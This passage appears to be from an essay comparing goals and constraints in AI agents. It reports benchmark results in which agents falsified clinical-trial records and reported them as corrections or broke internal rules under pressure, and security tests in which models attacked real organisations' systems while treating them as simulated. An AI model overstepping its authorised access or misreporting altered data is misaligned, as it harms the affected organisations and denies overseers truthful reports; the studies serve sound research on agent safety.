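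One participant replied that power is useful for virtue too, since an agent devoted to equality could take over the world and make everyone equal. Another answered that such an agent is trying to maximize virtue, while a virtuous agent just does the virtuous thing. MacDermott thought both kinds were conceivable: one that works hard now so it can embody its virtue more fully later, and one that embodies it now without worrying about the future.

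A further example suggests that time horizon, rather than virtue, is what separates them. A superintelligent child who wants only to get as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes has no use for conquering the world, because that would take too long. The child is harmless in this respect because of its short time horizon, one of the two conditions Carlsmith identified, even though it isn't virtuous or following any constraint. Someone with a long horizon and a virtue to maximize would have plenty of use for power.

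Other replies concerned the part of the agent that plans the party. If it is good at planning, something has to keep it serving the friendship. One participant pointed out that anyone who knew how to do this could use the same method to build a system that carries out limited tasks for people, without virtues. MacDermott suggested that a task done for friendship's sake would come with limits on how to do it, and the participant answered that this is true of any task done as a means to something else. Another participant doubted that virtues offer a general method for choosing actions, because a programmer would have to specify what a loyal friend does in every situation.

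Constraints still have a limited advantage. A flat refusal to lie gives an agent no reason to want money or influence. But people will want agents to complete long and difficult tasks, and such a task can give an agent a reason to want both. The important question is then whether the agent keeps to the constraint when breaking it would help with the task, which researchers can now test.

### Agents under pressure to reach a target

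*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated jobs for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Each agent received a role with ethical or legal limits, a task, and a numerical target that it could not reach honestly, or could reach more easily by cheating. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. One model treated the other 25 records as apparent data entry errors, changed the test results and reported the changes as corrections.

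Each job came in two versions. In the first, the agent was told to make sure it reached the target. In the second, it was only told what depended on reaching it. Across the 12 models, agents deliberately broke the limits in 298 of 950 valid runs, or 31%. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In 50 pairs of runs, the agent broke the limits only in the first version, and in 30 pairs only in the second.

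Ignorance explains few of these violations, since the models rated 247 of the 298 as unethical when Li and colleagues later asked them to judge their own runs. The models had the concept of wrongdoing, but it did not reliably control what they did. Small changes in setting also had a large effect. Models preparing a paper for a journal manipulated their data in 66.7% of runs, while models doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%.

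Newer models were not consistently better either. The violation rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, including from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. These figures come from a stress test that used invented jobs and other AI models as judges, so they aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 97 office scenarios and scored violations with code. In each scenario, the agent could finish its task only by overriding something it had no authority to override, such as a missing signature on a payment. In one version, the user mentioned the rule when assigning the task. In another, the rule was in an internal document that the agent had to consult. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to finish, in the form of instructions to see the job through and up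 to six automatic messages sending the agent back to work. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 openly available models broke the rule.

| Where the agent met the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 99% of the violations of document rules that agents committed under pressure to finish, the section containing the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of runs that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it, and the most common justification was the user's goal. Agents often found that the normal procedure was blocked and used an emergency procedure whose conditions they didn't meet, which is an instance of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

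The rule was identical in both versions, so how closely the agents followed it depended on how they received it. Evolved aversions similarly respond to a cue rather than to the fact it indicates. Models may have learned in training that they must obey what a user says, and a sentence in a finance manual may not trigger the same response.

The models differed far more than the averages suggest. Without pressure, six of them broke document rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, the rate was 1.0% for GLM 5.3 and 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Constraints can evidently hold quite well in some systems and hardly at all in others, so it is hard to believe that a motive is durable because it is a constraint.

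Neither benchmark compares goals and constraints on equal terms. In every violation, an agent put an assigned goal ahead of a constraint, but nobody had trained the two equally hard and then put them under equal pressure. Agents in the office scenarios also had no way to ask for permission, so they could comply only by leaving the work unfinished. Still, the results count against the idea that agents will put a stated constraint ahead of a goal simply because the constraint concerns an act.

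### Models that believed, or said, they were in a simulation

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had entered the computer systems of three real organizations during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a long assessment of why the models had behaved this way.

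The models could be compared with siblings who grow up apart and so miss the cue for the aversion to incest. Perhaps the models had a working constraint against attacking real systems, but the false instruction removed the cue that would have triggered it. Anthropic first gave a similar explanation, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise.

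Some of the later evidence fits that explanation. The researchers reran parts of the incidents from midway through, after editing what the model had just seen. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the model was on the public internet, it never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. An internal research model had stopped on its own after recognizing the name of a real company. When the researchers added to its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

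Other results are hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the system's responses one at a time and judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence only about 1% of the time. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the surroundings were real raised the share of reruns in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but it took unauthorized actions in about 45% of reruns either way. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time and more often withdrew the admission.

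Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and the comparison with siblings fails in this respect. The cue for siblings is whether they grew up together, which was settled long before either could be tempted. The models' constraint depended on their own judgement about whether their surroundings were real, which they made while trying to finish a task that would go better if the answer was no. A constraint that depends on such a judgement holds only if the agent is willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

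Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. In reruns it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly confined to reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model had something like a constraint against acting without permission, but it rarely checked whether it had permission. It had broken no limits in Li and colleagues' 80 runs, so a perfect score in one kind of test is poor evidence about how a model will behave in another.

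Misconduct of this sort also doesn't require a false instruction. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorized actions there as well.

The experiments also give some idea of how quickly a constraint can weaken. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Restraint also looked much stronger when it required little sacrifice, as the aversion to incest does. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its original target.

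Training can make it easier for a model to stop. Anthropic had developed practice tasks that could not be completed legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The researchers later trained a partly trained version of the model on a wider range of such tasks. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 6 to 2, while the released model scored 4. This result supports teaching AI systems to accept failure. It does not show that constraints last longer than goals, because the experiment varied how much the model practiced giving up and did not compare training on constraints with training on outcomes.
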